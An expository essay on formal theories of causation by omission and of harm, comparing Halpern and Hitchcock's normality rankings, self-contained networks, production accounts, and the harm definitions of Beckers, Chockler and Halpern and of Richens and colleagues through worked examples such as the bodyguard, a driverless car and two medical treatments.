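The reasoning that counts the bodyguard, who could easily have saved the victim, as a cause also counts people who had nothing to do with the matter. In an example that *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) takes from Hart and Honoré, a flower lives if at least one person waters it. The gardener is responsible for watering it and the Queen is not. Neither waters it, and it dies. If G represents the gardener's watering and Q the Queen's, the flower lives if G ∨ Q, that is, if G or Q is 1. Setting either variable to 1 would have saved the flower, so the gardener's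 failure and the Queen's are both actual causes of its death, as is the failure of anyone else the modeller includes.

Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, points out that if an absence causes whatever would not have happened without it, then one cause of a woman's drinking coffee in Mexico City is that Beebee did not shoot her before she could put the kettle on. People do not talk like this, so Beebee looks for the rule they follow when they call an absence a cause. In one of her examples, Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour, then stops, and they die. People say that Flora's failure to water the orchids caused their death, but they do not say this of the other neighbours, who could have watered them too. Hart and Honoré would explain the difference by abnormality, since Flora normally waters the orchids and the others do not.

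Abnormality can't be the whole explanation. When a man ignores his dog's eye disease and the dog goes blind, people blame his neglect even if he has always neglected the dog. When a rotten tree crushes some rare flowers, people blame the park ranger who had a legal duty to inspect it, even if it was her first day. Beebee takes this point from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton and adds that breaking almost any kind of rule can have this effect. If England lose because nobody reaches a cross, fans blame the striker and not the goalkeeper, although the goalkeeper would also have scored had he got there. Beebee concludes that people call an absence a cause if the outcome depended on it and it was either abnormal or a breach of some norm.

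Beebee thinks this describes how people talk but cannot be what causation is, because then whether a failure caused a death would depend on human rules. Sometimes there would be no answer. If Flora does favours for all her neighbours but always gives up after about a month, nobody can say whether her stopping after thirty days is normal. Beebee also considers an alternative without norms, in which an absence is a cause only if the missing event could easily have happened. But people still blame the hopeless dog owner, who was never likely to take the dog to a vet, and she sees no principled way to decide how easily the event must have been able to happen. She thinks absences never cause anything. It can still be true that the plants died because nobody watered them, since one can explain an event by describing its causal history, and that description may mention what was missing.

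A modeller who wants to match human judgment can set aside the question of what causation really is and use Beebee's description of how people talk, but this requires putting norms into the model. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* does this by specifying a default world alongside the actual one. In the default world, the gardener waters the flower, the Queen does not, and the flower lives. In the actual world, nobody waters it and it dies. Only the gardener's value differs between the two worlds, so only the gardener's failure counts as the cause. The flower's equation is symmetrical between the gardener and the Queen, so the distinction comes entirely from the default values the modeller gave them, 1 for the gardener and 0 for the Queen.

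### Ranking worlds by normality

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, first repaired his and Pearl's definition by adding a theory of defaults, and he and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock developed the repair further. They define a world as any assignment of values to the model's variables, and they rank worlds by how normal they are. They then add to AC2 the requirement that the witness, the alternative world in which the outcome doesn't happen, be at least as normal as the actual world. People seem to reason similarly. When they wonder how an accident might have been avoided, they tend to imagine changing what was unusual about the day rather than what was routine.

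In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a patient named Billy is ill on Monday in a hospital with 100 doctors. The hospital has assigned doctor 1 to him, but she forgets to treat him, nobody else does either, and he is still ill on Tuesday. Any of the 100 could have cured him, so the unrepaired definition yields 100 causes. Halpern and Hitchcock give each world a number that rises as the world becomes less normal:

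- 0 if no doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him,
- 1 if one doctor is assigned and treats him,
- 2 if one doctor is assigned and nobody treats him,
- 3 if one doctor is assigned and a different one treats him.

The actual world has rank 2. The world in which doctor 1 treats Billy has rank 1, so it can serve as a witness, and her failure to treat him is a cause of his illness. The world in which doctor 57 treats him has rank 3, which is less normal than what happened, so doctor 57's failure is not a cause. The verdict seems right, but it depends mostly on the ranks, which follow the hospital's list of assignments.

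The ranking can also express philosophical disagreements about omissions. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a heatwave in which a neighbour fails to water some flowers while their owner is on holiday. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, N be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D be 1 if the flowers die. The equation, D = H × (1 − N), has the same form as the one for Alice and the bodyguard, with the heat in Alice's place and the neighbour in the bodyguard's. Everyone in the dispute can accept this equation, but they disagree about how to rank the world in which the neighbour waters the flowers, which is the witness for counting her omission as a cause.

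| View of omissions | How normal is the world in which the neighbour waters? | Is her failure a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| They are never causes (Beebee, Michael Moore) | Less normal than the actual world | No |
| They are genuine causes (David Lewis, Jonathan Schaffer) | More normal than the actual world, and nearly as normal as one with cool weather | Yes, and nearly as good a cause as the heat |
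| They have a secondary status (Phil Dowe, Ned Hall) | At least as normal as the actual world, but less normal than one with cool weather | Yes, but a weaker cause than the heat |
| It depends on norms (Sarah McGrath) | At least as normal as the actual world only if she was supposed to water | Only if she was supposed to water |

In the middle rows, Halpern and Hitchcock grade causes by how normal their best witnesses are, and they cite an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser as support. In the experiment's story, the receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Department policy lets administrative assistants take them but tells professors to buy their own. An assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later there is none left for an important message. On a scale from −3 to +3, people's average agreement that each had caused the problem was 2.2 for the professor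 and −1.2 for the assistant. Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53.

Here too the outcome needs both contributions, so the equation has the form D = A ∧ W, but this time both contributions are acts. People therefore draw a causal distinction between two agents in symmetrical positions even when neither has omitted anything, provided that one of them has broken a rule. A contribution seems to count as abnormal when it breaks a rule, whether it is an act or an omission, and an omission counts as less of a cause largely because most omissions break no rule.

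Halpern and Hitchcock worry that the ranking gives the modeller too much freedom, since he can refute almost any causal claim by ranking the actual world above every possible witness. They reply that he has to defend his ranking, as a lawyer would in court, and can appeal to recognised kinds of norm, including statistical frequencies, moral rules, institutional policies and the proper functioning of hearts and spark plugs. They also accept that their account makes actual causation depend partly on values and context. They think the objective part of causation lies in the equations, which describe what would happen under interventions, and that the question of who caused a particular outcome is not objective in that way.

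Ranking worlds separates causes from non-causes and better causes from worse ones, but it still does not distinguish doing from allowing. If joggers normally run past ponds, the jogger's run is no longer a cause in the model, and he has no more connection to the drowning than somebody who was at home in bed. Yet somebody who allows a harm could have prevented it, and a model of allowing has to keep that connection.

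### Self-contained networks

Hitchcock instead leaves the omission connected to the harm and asks what kind of connection it is. He starts from the idea that some causal stories are complete as they stand, such as "She poisoned the drink and he died." A listener told that "the bodyguard did not give an antidote and he died" is left wondering why anybody needed an antidote.

To make this precise, Hitchcock gives each variable a default value, the one it takes in the normal course of events, and treats any other value as deviant. A variable's parents are the variables that appear on the right-hand side of its equation. The causal network connecting X to Y consists of all the variables on paths that lead from X to Y, including X and Y themselves. As Colombo quotes his definition, such a network is self-contained if and only if every variable in it that has parents in it takes a default value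 when

- all its parents inside the network take default values, and
- its parents outside the network take their actual values.

If nothing inside a self-contained network departs from the normal course of events, nothing abnormal comes out of it. Colombo uses this property to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. An agent does harm if the harm depends on the agent's conduct within a self-contained network, and allows harm if it depends on that conduct within a network that is not self-contained.

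In the case of Alice and the bodyguard, we can take 0 as the default for all three variables, since people do not usually poison drinks or hand out antidotes, and the victim would normally go on living. The network connecting Alice to the death is {A, D}, and only D has a parent inside it. If A is set to its default, 0, and B, which lies outside the network, keeps its actual value, 0, then D = 0 ∧ ¬0 = 0, which is D's default. The network is therefore self-contained. Since the death also depends on A, Alice does harm.

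The network connecting the bodyguard to the death is {B, D}. If B takes its default value, 0, and A keeps its actual value, 1, then D = 1 ∧ ¬0 = 1, which is deviant. The victim dies even though the bodyguard does what anyone would expect, so the explanation must lie outside the network, with the poison, and the network is not self-contained. But the death still depends on B, since the antidote would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard allows harm.

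Renaming a variable no longer changes the verdict, because replacing B with W also turns the default of 0 for giving the antidote into a default of 1 for withholding it. The definition also separates the two men at the pond, whose cases share the equation D = P. For the push, the default for P is 0, which gives D = 0, so the network is self-contained and the man who pushes does harm. For the jogger, P = 1 means that he passes by, and Colombo takes this as the default. The equation then gives D = 1, so the network is not self-contained and the jogger allows harm.

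### A bodyguard with a duty

The bodyguard's employer, however, pays him to keep the victim alive, so we could reasonably say that giving the antidote is the normal course of events. Suppose the modeller therefore changes only B's default, from 0 to 1. Setting B to its new default, with A still at 1, gives D = 1 ∧ ¬1 = 0, which is D's default value. The network {B, D} is now self-contained, so the bodyguard does harm instead of allowing a death, although no equation has changed and nobody in the story has behaved differently. Alice still does harm, because her calculation has not changed.

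This follows from the definition whenever the network has only two variables, an agent's choice between two options and a harm that is itself deviant. If the harm depends on the choice, only one option leads to it, and the agent must have taken that option because the harm happened. The network is self-contained if the default option avoids the harm, in which case the agent departed from the default, and it is not self-contained if the agent kept to the default. So in these simple cases "does harm" means only that the harm depended on the choice and the choice was deviant. By the same reasoning, the assistant who takes a pen as usual merely allows the shortage, although taking a pen is plainly an act.

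Longer networks require more labels. In McMahan's case of the burning building, the jumper dies if he jumps and the net is gone, and the net is gone if somebody takes it. If the modeller counts the net's presence as normal, the network from the taking to the death is self-contained, and whoever takes the net does harm. If the modeller counts bare ground as normal, because the net is there only thanks to the firefighter, leaving the net alone leads to a deviant state. The network is then not self-contained, and whoever takes the net allows harm. McMahan wants to say that the jumper's enemy does harm by taking the net but the firefighter only allows it, so the modeller must choose a different default for each, although the equations are the same.

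This is arguably a success, because people do seem to reclassify an omission when they think that somebody had to act. On Colombo's definition, the parent who starves a baby and Foot's absent actor both count as doing harm, because feeding the baby and turning up are the defaults. The court in R v Pittwood reasoned similarly from the gatekeeper's duty. Two readers can also accept the same equations but classify the conduct differently because they expect different things, which would fit the difference between Mayan and Western judgments. Colombo welcomes this consequence and holds that there is not always a fact of the matter about whether conduct is doing or allowing. She treats the two labels as a heuristic that summarizes what people expect and what they think right, and that is fairly reliable in ordinary cases but less so in unfamiliar ones.

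This model does not derive the moral difference from the causal structure. The modeller decided that the bodyguard had a duty, changed the default from 0 to 1, and got the verdict that he did something worse than allowing. A robot that used the doctrine of doing and allowing to work out whether it has to fetch an antidote would face a circular problem. It must first classify its own failure to fetch the antidote, and for that it needs a default, which depends on whether it was supposed to fetch it. Halpern and Hitchcock notice the same circularity in the story about the pens. The department's policy settles who broke a rule before anybody asks who caused the problem. If the rule had been "don't cause problems", nobody could have applied it without already knowing who had caused one.

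A designer could avoid circular moral judgments by taking as the default whatever agents of this kind usually do, but this can excuse habitual wrongdoing. If Alice poisoned a drink every evening, the default for A would be 1, the network {A, D} would no longer be self-contained, and she would count as merely allowing her victims to die. Some readers of Halpern and Hitchcock objected that poisoning drinks is what assassins usually do. Halpern and Hitchcock replied that it is still morally wrong and is unusual from the victim's point of view. This is sensible, but it relies on a moral norm again. Livengood similarly asked them whether a neighbour who has promised to water the flowers, but whom everyone knows to be unreliable, can escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Their hunch is that she is no less to blame, though people may see her as less of a cause because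 the owner chose her.

The equations still show whether the harm depended on the agent at all, and in a long network they can derive from a few labels a verdict that would be hard to reach by inspection. They also keep the moral judgment in one place, where a critic can find it and object to it. But in the cases where people most want to distinguish acts from omissions, two agents occupy symmetrical positions in the same equation, so only the defaults can distinguish them. Even with sensible defaults, the account fails in some cases. For instance, it has trouble with Sassan because it requires ordinary but-for dependence. Formal definitions of harm need a similar input, either a default action or a default utility. Custom and contract supply a default for a human bodyguard, but there may be no settled expectation for a driverless car or a robot in somebody's kitchen, and the designer then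 has to choose one.

### Production and dependence

A designer who would rather not choose can look for the missing information in physics. In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Ned Hall argued that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Dependence is roughly what the but-for test measures. In production, one event helps bring about another through a continuous series of events. The victim's death depends on both Alice and the bodyguard, but only Alice helps produce it. Her poison passes from her hand into the drink and then into the victim's body, while nothing passes from the bodyguard to the victim. In Phil Dowe's stricter physical account, causes and effects are linked by processes that carry conserved quantities such as energy and momentum. An absence carries nothing, so Dowe denies that omissions are causes in the full sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports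 that he instead places absences in a cause-like relation he calls ersatz causation.

Production distinguishes acts from omissions, which the equations could not do. Renaming the bodyguard's inaction "withholding" has no effect, because the new name does not create a physical process between him and the victim. The modeller does not need to specify defaults or look up duties. Two observers from different cultures should in principle agree about which processes took place, and so should the readings from a camera and a set of force sensors. Production also separates Sassan from Baxter without freezing any variables, because only Sassan's bullet reached Victor. For the push and the jogger's run, it gives the verdicts that most people would give.

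The theory has trouble with causes that work by removing a barrier. In many guns, the trigger only releases a catch, and the energy that drives the bullet comes from a spring and the powder, so the process that begins with the finger ends at the catch. On a strict reading, the person who pulls the trigger does not produce the death, and if Sassan's gun worked this way, he would stand in the same relation to Victor as the bodyguard to the poisoned man. Hall can answer that Sassan is still a cause because, with Baxter out of the way, the death depends on him. But this puts Sassan in the same class as the bodyguard, and the theory was meant to separate people like them. A doctor who switches off a ventilator also only allows the death on this reading, since the patient dies from lack of air and not from anything the doctor transmits. That verdict matches English law, but on the same reading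 a burglar who flipped the switch to keep a witness quiet would also only allow the death, which hardly anyone would accept.

Production also fails to distinguish the gardener from the Queen. Neither of them sends anything to the flower, so neither produces its death. If the designer uses dependence to blame the gardener, the Queen counts as a cause too, and a norm is again needed to exclude her. The starving baby raises the same difficulty, since neither the parent nor a stranger in the next town produces anything.

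One could also combine the two relations and hope that each makes up for what the other lacks. Gallow (2018), in *Causation as Production and Dependence*, builds such a theory using causal models that add to the usual variables and equations a list of which values are default and which are deviant.

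## When does a formal definition of harm count failing to help?

A designer can use a definition of causation to establish that a man drowned because a jogger ran on, but needs a definition of harm to establish that the jogger harmed him. The most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. This is close to the but-for test, with the person's well-being as the outcome, and it fails in similar cases.

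The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines that Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack leaves him no worse off, and the account implies that it did not harm him. The account also counts too much as harm, as when Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so Batman counts as having harmed him, although most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him. Because of problems like these, Bradley recommended giving up the notion of harm, which he called a "Frankensteinian jumble".

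### A default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to save the notion with causal models. Their models contain a variable O for the outcome, a utility function u that scores each outcome from 0 to 1 for the person concerned, and a default utility d, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as a harm. Suppose that the agent did x and the outcome was o. Then doing x harmed the person if

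- H1: u(o) < d, so the outcome is below the default, and
- H2: for some alternative x′ and some better outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

"Caused" in H2 refers to Halpern's definition of actual cause, which lets the modeller hold other variables at their actual values. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack counts as a cause of his death.

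In the golf clubs example, let G be 1 if Batman gives the clubs away and 0 if he keeps them, and let O be 1 if Robin ends up with clubs and 0 if he doesn't. The equation is O = G, and in the story both are 0. H2 holds because Robin would have been better off if G had been 1, so the verdict depends on H1. Robin has no reason in the story to expect clubs, so Beckers and colleagues set d at the utility of having none. Robin is at this default, so H1 fails and Batman has not harmed him. If Batman were instead a professional golfer who had bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every season, the default would plausibly rise to having clubs, and Batman would harm Robin by keeping them.

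The same equation, and possibly the same utilities, can describe a customer who considers tipping a waiter but doesn't. In the United States, waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, so Beckers and colleagues take receiving a tip as the default and conclude that the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, so the customer does not harm the waiter. They give no rule for choosing the default and expect reasonable people to disagree about it, which they regard as an advantage. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanasia, for instance, can agree on the causal model and argue about the default.

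An outcome below the default isn't enough for harm, because H2 also requires a better alternative. Suppose Barney has a painful disease. He takes pill A on Monday but, because somebody has misinformed him, doesn't take pill B on Tuesday, and he is only partly cured. Both pills together would have cured him completely, and without pill A nothing would have helped. If the default is full health, Barney ends up below it, but taking pill A does not harm him, since he would have been worse off without it. Not taking pill B meets both conditions, so this omission does harm him.

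This default differs from the default values in Hitchcock's self-contained networks, which can describe what each agent normally does, because d describes only how well off the victim should be. In the case of Alice, who poisons a drink, and the bodyguard, who withholds the antidote, there is one victim and so one default utility. The utility of his death is below any sensible default, and he would have lived if either agent had acted differently. H1 and H2 therefore hold for both agents, and the definition counts both as harming him. Lowering d to the utility of being dead would clear the bodyguard, but it would also clear Alice. The definition can distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit him, but it doesn't distinguish doing harm from allowing it.

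The jogger likewise harms the man in the pond, unless the modeller sets a lower default for people who are already drowning. Beckers and colleagues let the default vary with the context, and they consider this possibility. In their example, Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river and breaks her arm in the process. If Veronica could have saved her without breaking it, the rescue harms Betty when the default is being safe and unhurt, but not when the default is drowning. They find the second default quite defensible, given Betty's situation. Under that default, a jogger who left Betty in the river would not harm her. The serious drawback is that somebody who pushed her head under would not harm her either.

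### The car and the fence

A driverless car detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. It would hit the other car in eight seconds, and its designers have assumed that a driver needs ten to take over, so it doesn't alert the driver. It steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have done. Beckers and colleagues model the case with these variables:

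- C is 1 if there is a stationary car ahead.
- F is 1 if the system steers into the fence and 0 if it does nothing, with F = C.
- FH is 1 if the car hits the fence, with FH = F.
- CH is 1 if it hits the other car, with CH = C ∧ ¬FH.

The outcome O is 1 if the car hits nothing, 0.5 if it hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. The driver's utility equals O. In the story, C, F and FH are 1, CH is 0 and O is 0.5.

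Suppose the default utility is 1, the utility of a driver who comes home uninjured. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. To test H2, we keep CH at its actual value of 0, since the car never hit the other car, and change F to 0. The car then hits nothing and O rises to 1, so H2 also holds. With this default, steering into the fence harmed the driver.

The manufacturer will object that without the swerve he would have been worse off. Beckers and colleagues therefore define a narrower notion, strict harm, which requires H1, H2 and a further condition:

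- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would have produced with nothing held fixed.

If we set F to 0 and let CH follow its equation, the car hits the other car and O is 0. Since 0.5 is greater than 0, H3 fails. The swerve harmed the driver but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

If the system had done nothing, O would have been 0, whereas steering into the fence would have made it 0.5. All three conditions hold in that case, so doing nothing would have strictly harmed the driver. Beckers and colleagues show that whenever an option harms without strictly harming, the alternative it is compared with would have caused strict harm. The omission is therefore the more serious harm in this example, which is the opposite of omission bias.

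The driver may instead complain that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. To represent this, the modeller gives F a third value, 2, for sounding the alert. If the driver is right about his skills, setting F to 2 gives O = 1 with nothing held fixed, and the swerve into the fence strictly harmed him. The two sides agree about what happened but disagree about which options belong in the model. A manufacturer can therefore improve its car's record by leaving out an option, and the definition gives no way to detect this.

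### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the comparative account but fix what the comparison is with. They choose a default action, written ā, and ask how the person would have fared if the agent had taken it. Leaving out background circumstances, the harm of an action a that led to outcome y is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)),

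where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y\* and U is the person's utility. The probability is that of getting y\* under the default action, given what actually happened. The second factor is how much better off the person would have been, or 0 if she would have been no better off. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities exchanged. To find the expected harm of an action before taking it, one averages h over the outcomes it may have.

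An agent who takes the default action does no harm, because the action is being compared with itself. If keeping one's golf clubs is the default, someone who keeps them does no harm. But when a customer has already paid a golf shop for clubs, the default is to hand them over, so a clerk who refuses harms the customer.

Because the default now belongs to the agent, Alice and the bodyguard can have different defaults. If life counts as 1 and death as 0, Alice does a harm of 1 when her default is to leave the drink clean. The bodyguard does a harm of 0 if his default is to withhold the antidote, but a harm of 1 if his contract makes giving it the default. Hitchcock's networks yield the same verdicts from the same kind of label.

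### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but Richens and colleagues hold that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anybody who would otherwise have lived.

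To calculate the harm, they suppose that three independent factors determine whether each patient survives. Half of all patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if he is resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Such a patient would also have died untreated, so with no treatment as the default action, the expected harm of treatment 1 is 0. A patient on treatment 2 dies if he is allergic. Half of the allergic patients are robust and would have lived untreated, so the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

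Treatment 2 also has a larger expected benefit. It saves patients who are neither robust nor allergic (probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4), while treatment 1 saves those who are neither robust nor resistant (probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. That gain is 0.3 for both treatments, so a designer who looks only at survival cannot tell them apart.

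The figure of 0.1 assumes that the factors are independent. If everyone with the allergy would have died untreated, the survival rate of treatment 2 would still be 80%, but its harm would be 0. If they would all have survived untreated, its harm would be 0.2. A trial that records only who lived and who died on each treatment cannot distinguish these cases, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Distinguishing them requires a causal model of why patients die.

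To make a machine avoid harm, Richens and colleagues replace utility with harm-penalised utility,

V = U − λh,

where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. With λ at 0 the agent maximises ordinary utility. For the two treatments, the expected value of V is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so any positive λ favours treatment 1.

This formula explains part of what Ritov and Baron found when they asked students how much risk they would accept from a vaccine. Suppose that not vaccinating is the default, that the disease kills 10 in 10,000 children, and that the vaccine kills r in 10,000, mostly children who would have escaped the disease. Vaccination then saves 10 − r lives on balance and does a harm of about r, so V is higher for vaccinating only if r is below 10/(1 + λ). A student who accepts a risk of up to 5 in 10,000 behaves as if λ were about 1. When the vaccine kills only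 children whom the disease would have killed anyway, its harm is 0 and there is no penalty, which fits the students' greater tolerance of risk in that version. But more than half still refused the maximum risk, which a penalty on counterfactual harm cannot explain.

### The doctor and the bystander

Now suppose that nobody treats the patient and he dies. Richens and colleagues describe two people who could have given him treatment 1, a doctor whose clinical guidelines require it and a passing bystander with no duty of care. In their account, the doctor's default action is to give treatment 1, and the bystander's is to do nothing.

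The bystander took the default, so the harm is 0. For the doctor, the expected harm of withholding treatment 1 is the probability that a patient dies without it but would have lived with it. Half the patients die untreated, and the treatment would have cured 60% of those, assuming its effect is independent of whether a patient would recover without it. The doctor's expected harm is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, three times that of treatment 2 in the earlier comparison. The doctor and the bystander get different harm values even though both did nothing and their patients had the same chances.

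If harm is measured against a default action, failing to help counts as harm exactly when the default action would have helped. Richens and colleagues do not say how to find the default in general. They compare choosing a default to choosing a control group in a medical trial, where asking whether a treatment works makes no sense without something to compare it with. This is a fair account of what questions about harm mean, but the designer of a rescue robot still has to decide whether the robot is more like the doctor or the bystander.

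### What a penalty for harm changes

A penalty for harm differs from ordinary caution. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, an investor has put $80 into the stock market, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant with a penalty on the variance of her return never makes the $10 trade, however strong the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is strong enough. The variance penalty does not distinguish losses the assistant causes from losses the market would have caused anyway.

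The third assistant is penalized for harm, measured against a default of leaving the investment alone. It never reduces her expected return. If λ is above about 12, it makes the clever trade, and if λ is below that, it multiplies the stake by 20. If the market falls after the clever trade, the assistant is not penalized for the loss, because she would have lost $10 more without the trade. The assistant can distinguish causing a loss from letting one happen because its designer supplied a model of the market and a default.

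Richens and colleagues prove that training a machine on feedback that penalises harmful actions cannot produce the same behaviour in every environment. For any objective that scores only actions, circumstances and outcomes, there is some change in how outcomes depend on actions that would lead a machine maximising that objective to do needless harm, even after retraining. An action is needlessly harmful, in effect, if another would do at least as much good on average with less harm. The proof assumes that the machine has at least two options besides the default and that the person cares about outcomes as well as about which action the machine takes. Harm-penalised utility avoids the problem for any positive λ, but only if the machine has a correct causal model of the new environment. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a damaging change is.

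Their experiment used a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The model predicts how much a given daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. Richens and colleagues took a dose of zero as the default, so a dose does harm if the patient's symptoms would have been milder without the drug. With λ at 0, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ at 100 it was 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small gains in average improvement came with large increases in expected harm. A dose that reduced the average improvement by 0.2% halved the expected harm, and one that reduced it by 2% cut the harm by 90%.

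These harms were calculated from a fitted model, not observed in patients. The experiment also defined utility only as the reduction in symptoms, so side effects did not count. The calculations still show that two policies with nearly the same average result can differ greatly in how often they leave somebody worse off than the default would have.

### The patient with a rare allergy

Beckers and colleagues object to the rule that an agent who takes the default action never does harm. In their example, a doctor prescribes a standard medicine, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. They think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, although the prescription was reasonable. But prescribing the medicine is the obvious default action, so the harm under this rule is 0. A default utility avoids this problem, because the patient's utility is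 below any plausible default d, whatever doctors normally do.

Richens and colleagues reply that, trivially, no action is harmful compared with itself, and that choosing an action as the baseline does not imply that it is harmless. Someone who asks whether the medicine hurt the patient wants a comparison with no medicine, and by that comparison the harm is positive. In a similar case that they discuss, a doctor follows the guidelines by giving treatment 2, and they choose no treatment as the default even though the guidelines require treatment. The drawback of this answer is that the doctor has both harmed and not harmed the patient, depending on the question. Beckers and colleagues respond that a default has little purpose if any action can be one. This objection is reasonable, but they have no general rule for choosing their own d either.

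Richens and colleagues reply with a version of the golf clubs example in which Eve plans to rob Robin but would be deterred if he were holding a club. Batman, who doesn't know this, keeps the clubs, and Eve robs Robin. Being robbed must fall below the default utility, or Eve would not count as harming Robin. But then Batman would count as harming him too, since giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. Richens and colleagues think Batman has only failed to benefit Robin, as in the original example. If keeping the clubs is Batman's default action, the harm is again 0.

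*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024), the longer journal version of the paper, accepts this result. On this view, Batman harms Robin by leaving him without golf clubs but deserves no blame, because this is different from causing Eve to rob him. Forest fires also cause harm without being blameworthy. The dispute is partly about what "harm" should mean. If harm is morally neutral, counting many failures to help as harms causes few problems, so long as another part of the system determines which harms matter. But a machine that had to obey a rule such as "do no harm" would break it through most of what it leaves undone if the definition included Batman's decision.

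Beckers and colleagues face a harder case when helping would have been useless. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, the soldier lives when the officer swims out. H1 and H2 are therefore both met, and the definition counts the officer as having harmed the soldier by staying put, although the soldier would have died either way. H3 does not block this verdict, because the alternative would have been equally bad, not worse. Richens and colleagues get a harm of 0, which seems right.

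The 2024 paper discusses a simpler, related case and sets it aside as a problem for theories of causation in general, which might need norms to solve it. The problem is indeed general, but a definition of harm based on actual causation inherits it. Under this definition, Batman's death can be attributed to the heart attack because other variables are held at their actual values, and the same method attributes harm to the officer.

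When a backup would have caused the same loss, Richens and colleagues can find harm only by adding a second choice, about which causal paths to count. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Compared with not stealing, Alice's theft does no harm, because Bob would have lost his clubs anyway. To get a positive number, the modeller leaves the path through Eve out of the calculation. In another story, a thief takes $1 from a man and so keeps a second thief from taking $2. In a third, somebody shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. These last two stories have the same causal model, but Richens and colleagues judge that the thief harmed his victim and the shooter did not, so they block the backup path in the theft and leave it open in the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller tailor the result.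 They seem to be right here, since the two stories differ in the agents' motives and the formula does not include motives.

### Adding up harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn their conditions into a number. If doing x rather than x′ caused outcome o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

and the harm of doing x is the largest such value over all the alternatives. The person's loss is measured from the default or from what the alternative would have given, whichever is lower. Suppose a customer with a $100 bill is expected to leave $20 but has only $5 in her wallet. If utility is the tip divided by 100, leaving $5 harms nobody, and leaving $1 does a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had $30, any tip of $20 or more would do no harm.

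With being cured as the default utility, the definition assigns treatment 1 a harm of 0.16, which is the probability that a patient dies on treatment 1 and would have survived on treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8). Treatment 2 gets 0.2, because it causes every death that follows it, even when the disease would have killed the patient later. Giving no treatment also counts as harm, at 0.46, because half the patients die and 92% of those would have lived on at least one of the treatments.

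| Option | Survival | Harm if the default action is no treatment | Harm if the default action is treatment 1 | Harm if the default utility is being cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

All three defaults rank treatment 1 above treatment 2, but they disagree about doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues find it absurd that, on the first default, a hospital could avoid all harm by treating nobody and would prefer this to giving treatment 2. Richens and colleagues, however, maximise V rather than minimise harm. With a value of 0.5 for no treatment, V is higher for treatment 2 than for no treatment as long as λ is below 3. But in the dose experiment they described a large λ as appropriate for medicine and used values up to 100. Richens and colleagues object to the last column because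 treatment 1 leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would. They say that people normally call such a treatment less effective for some patients, not harmful to them.

When an action affects many people, the simplest method is to add up the harm to each. Beckers and colleagues apply it to Billy, a healthy man who walks past a hospital where five patients each need a different organ. Killing him would save all five, so a machine that maximised total utility would recommend it. Their default is that Billy and the patients all stay in their current state of health. Compared with that default, taking his organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, so the hospital should let him go.

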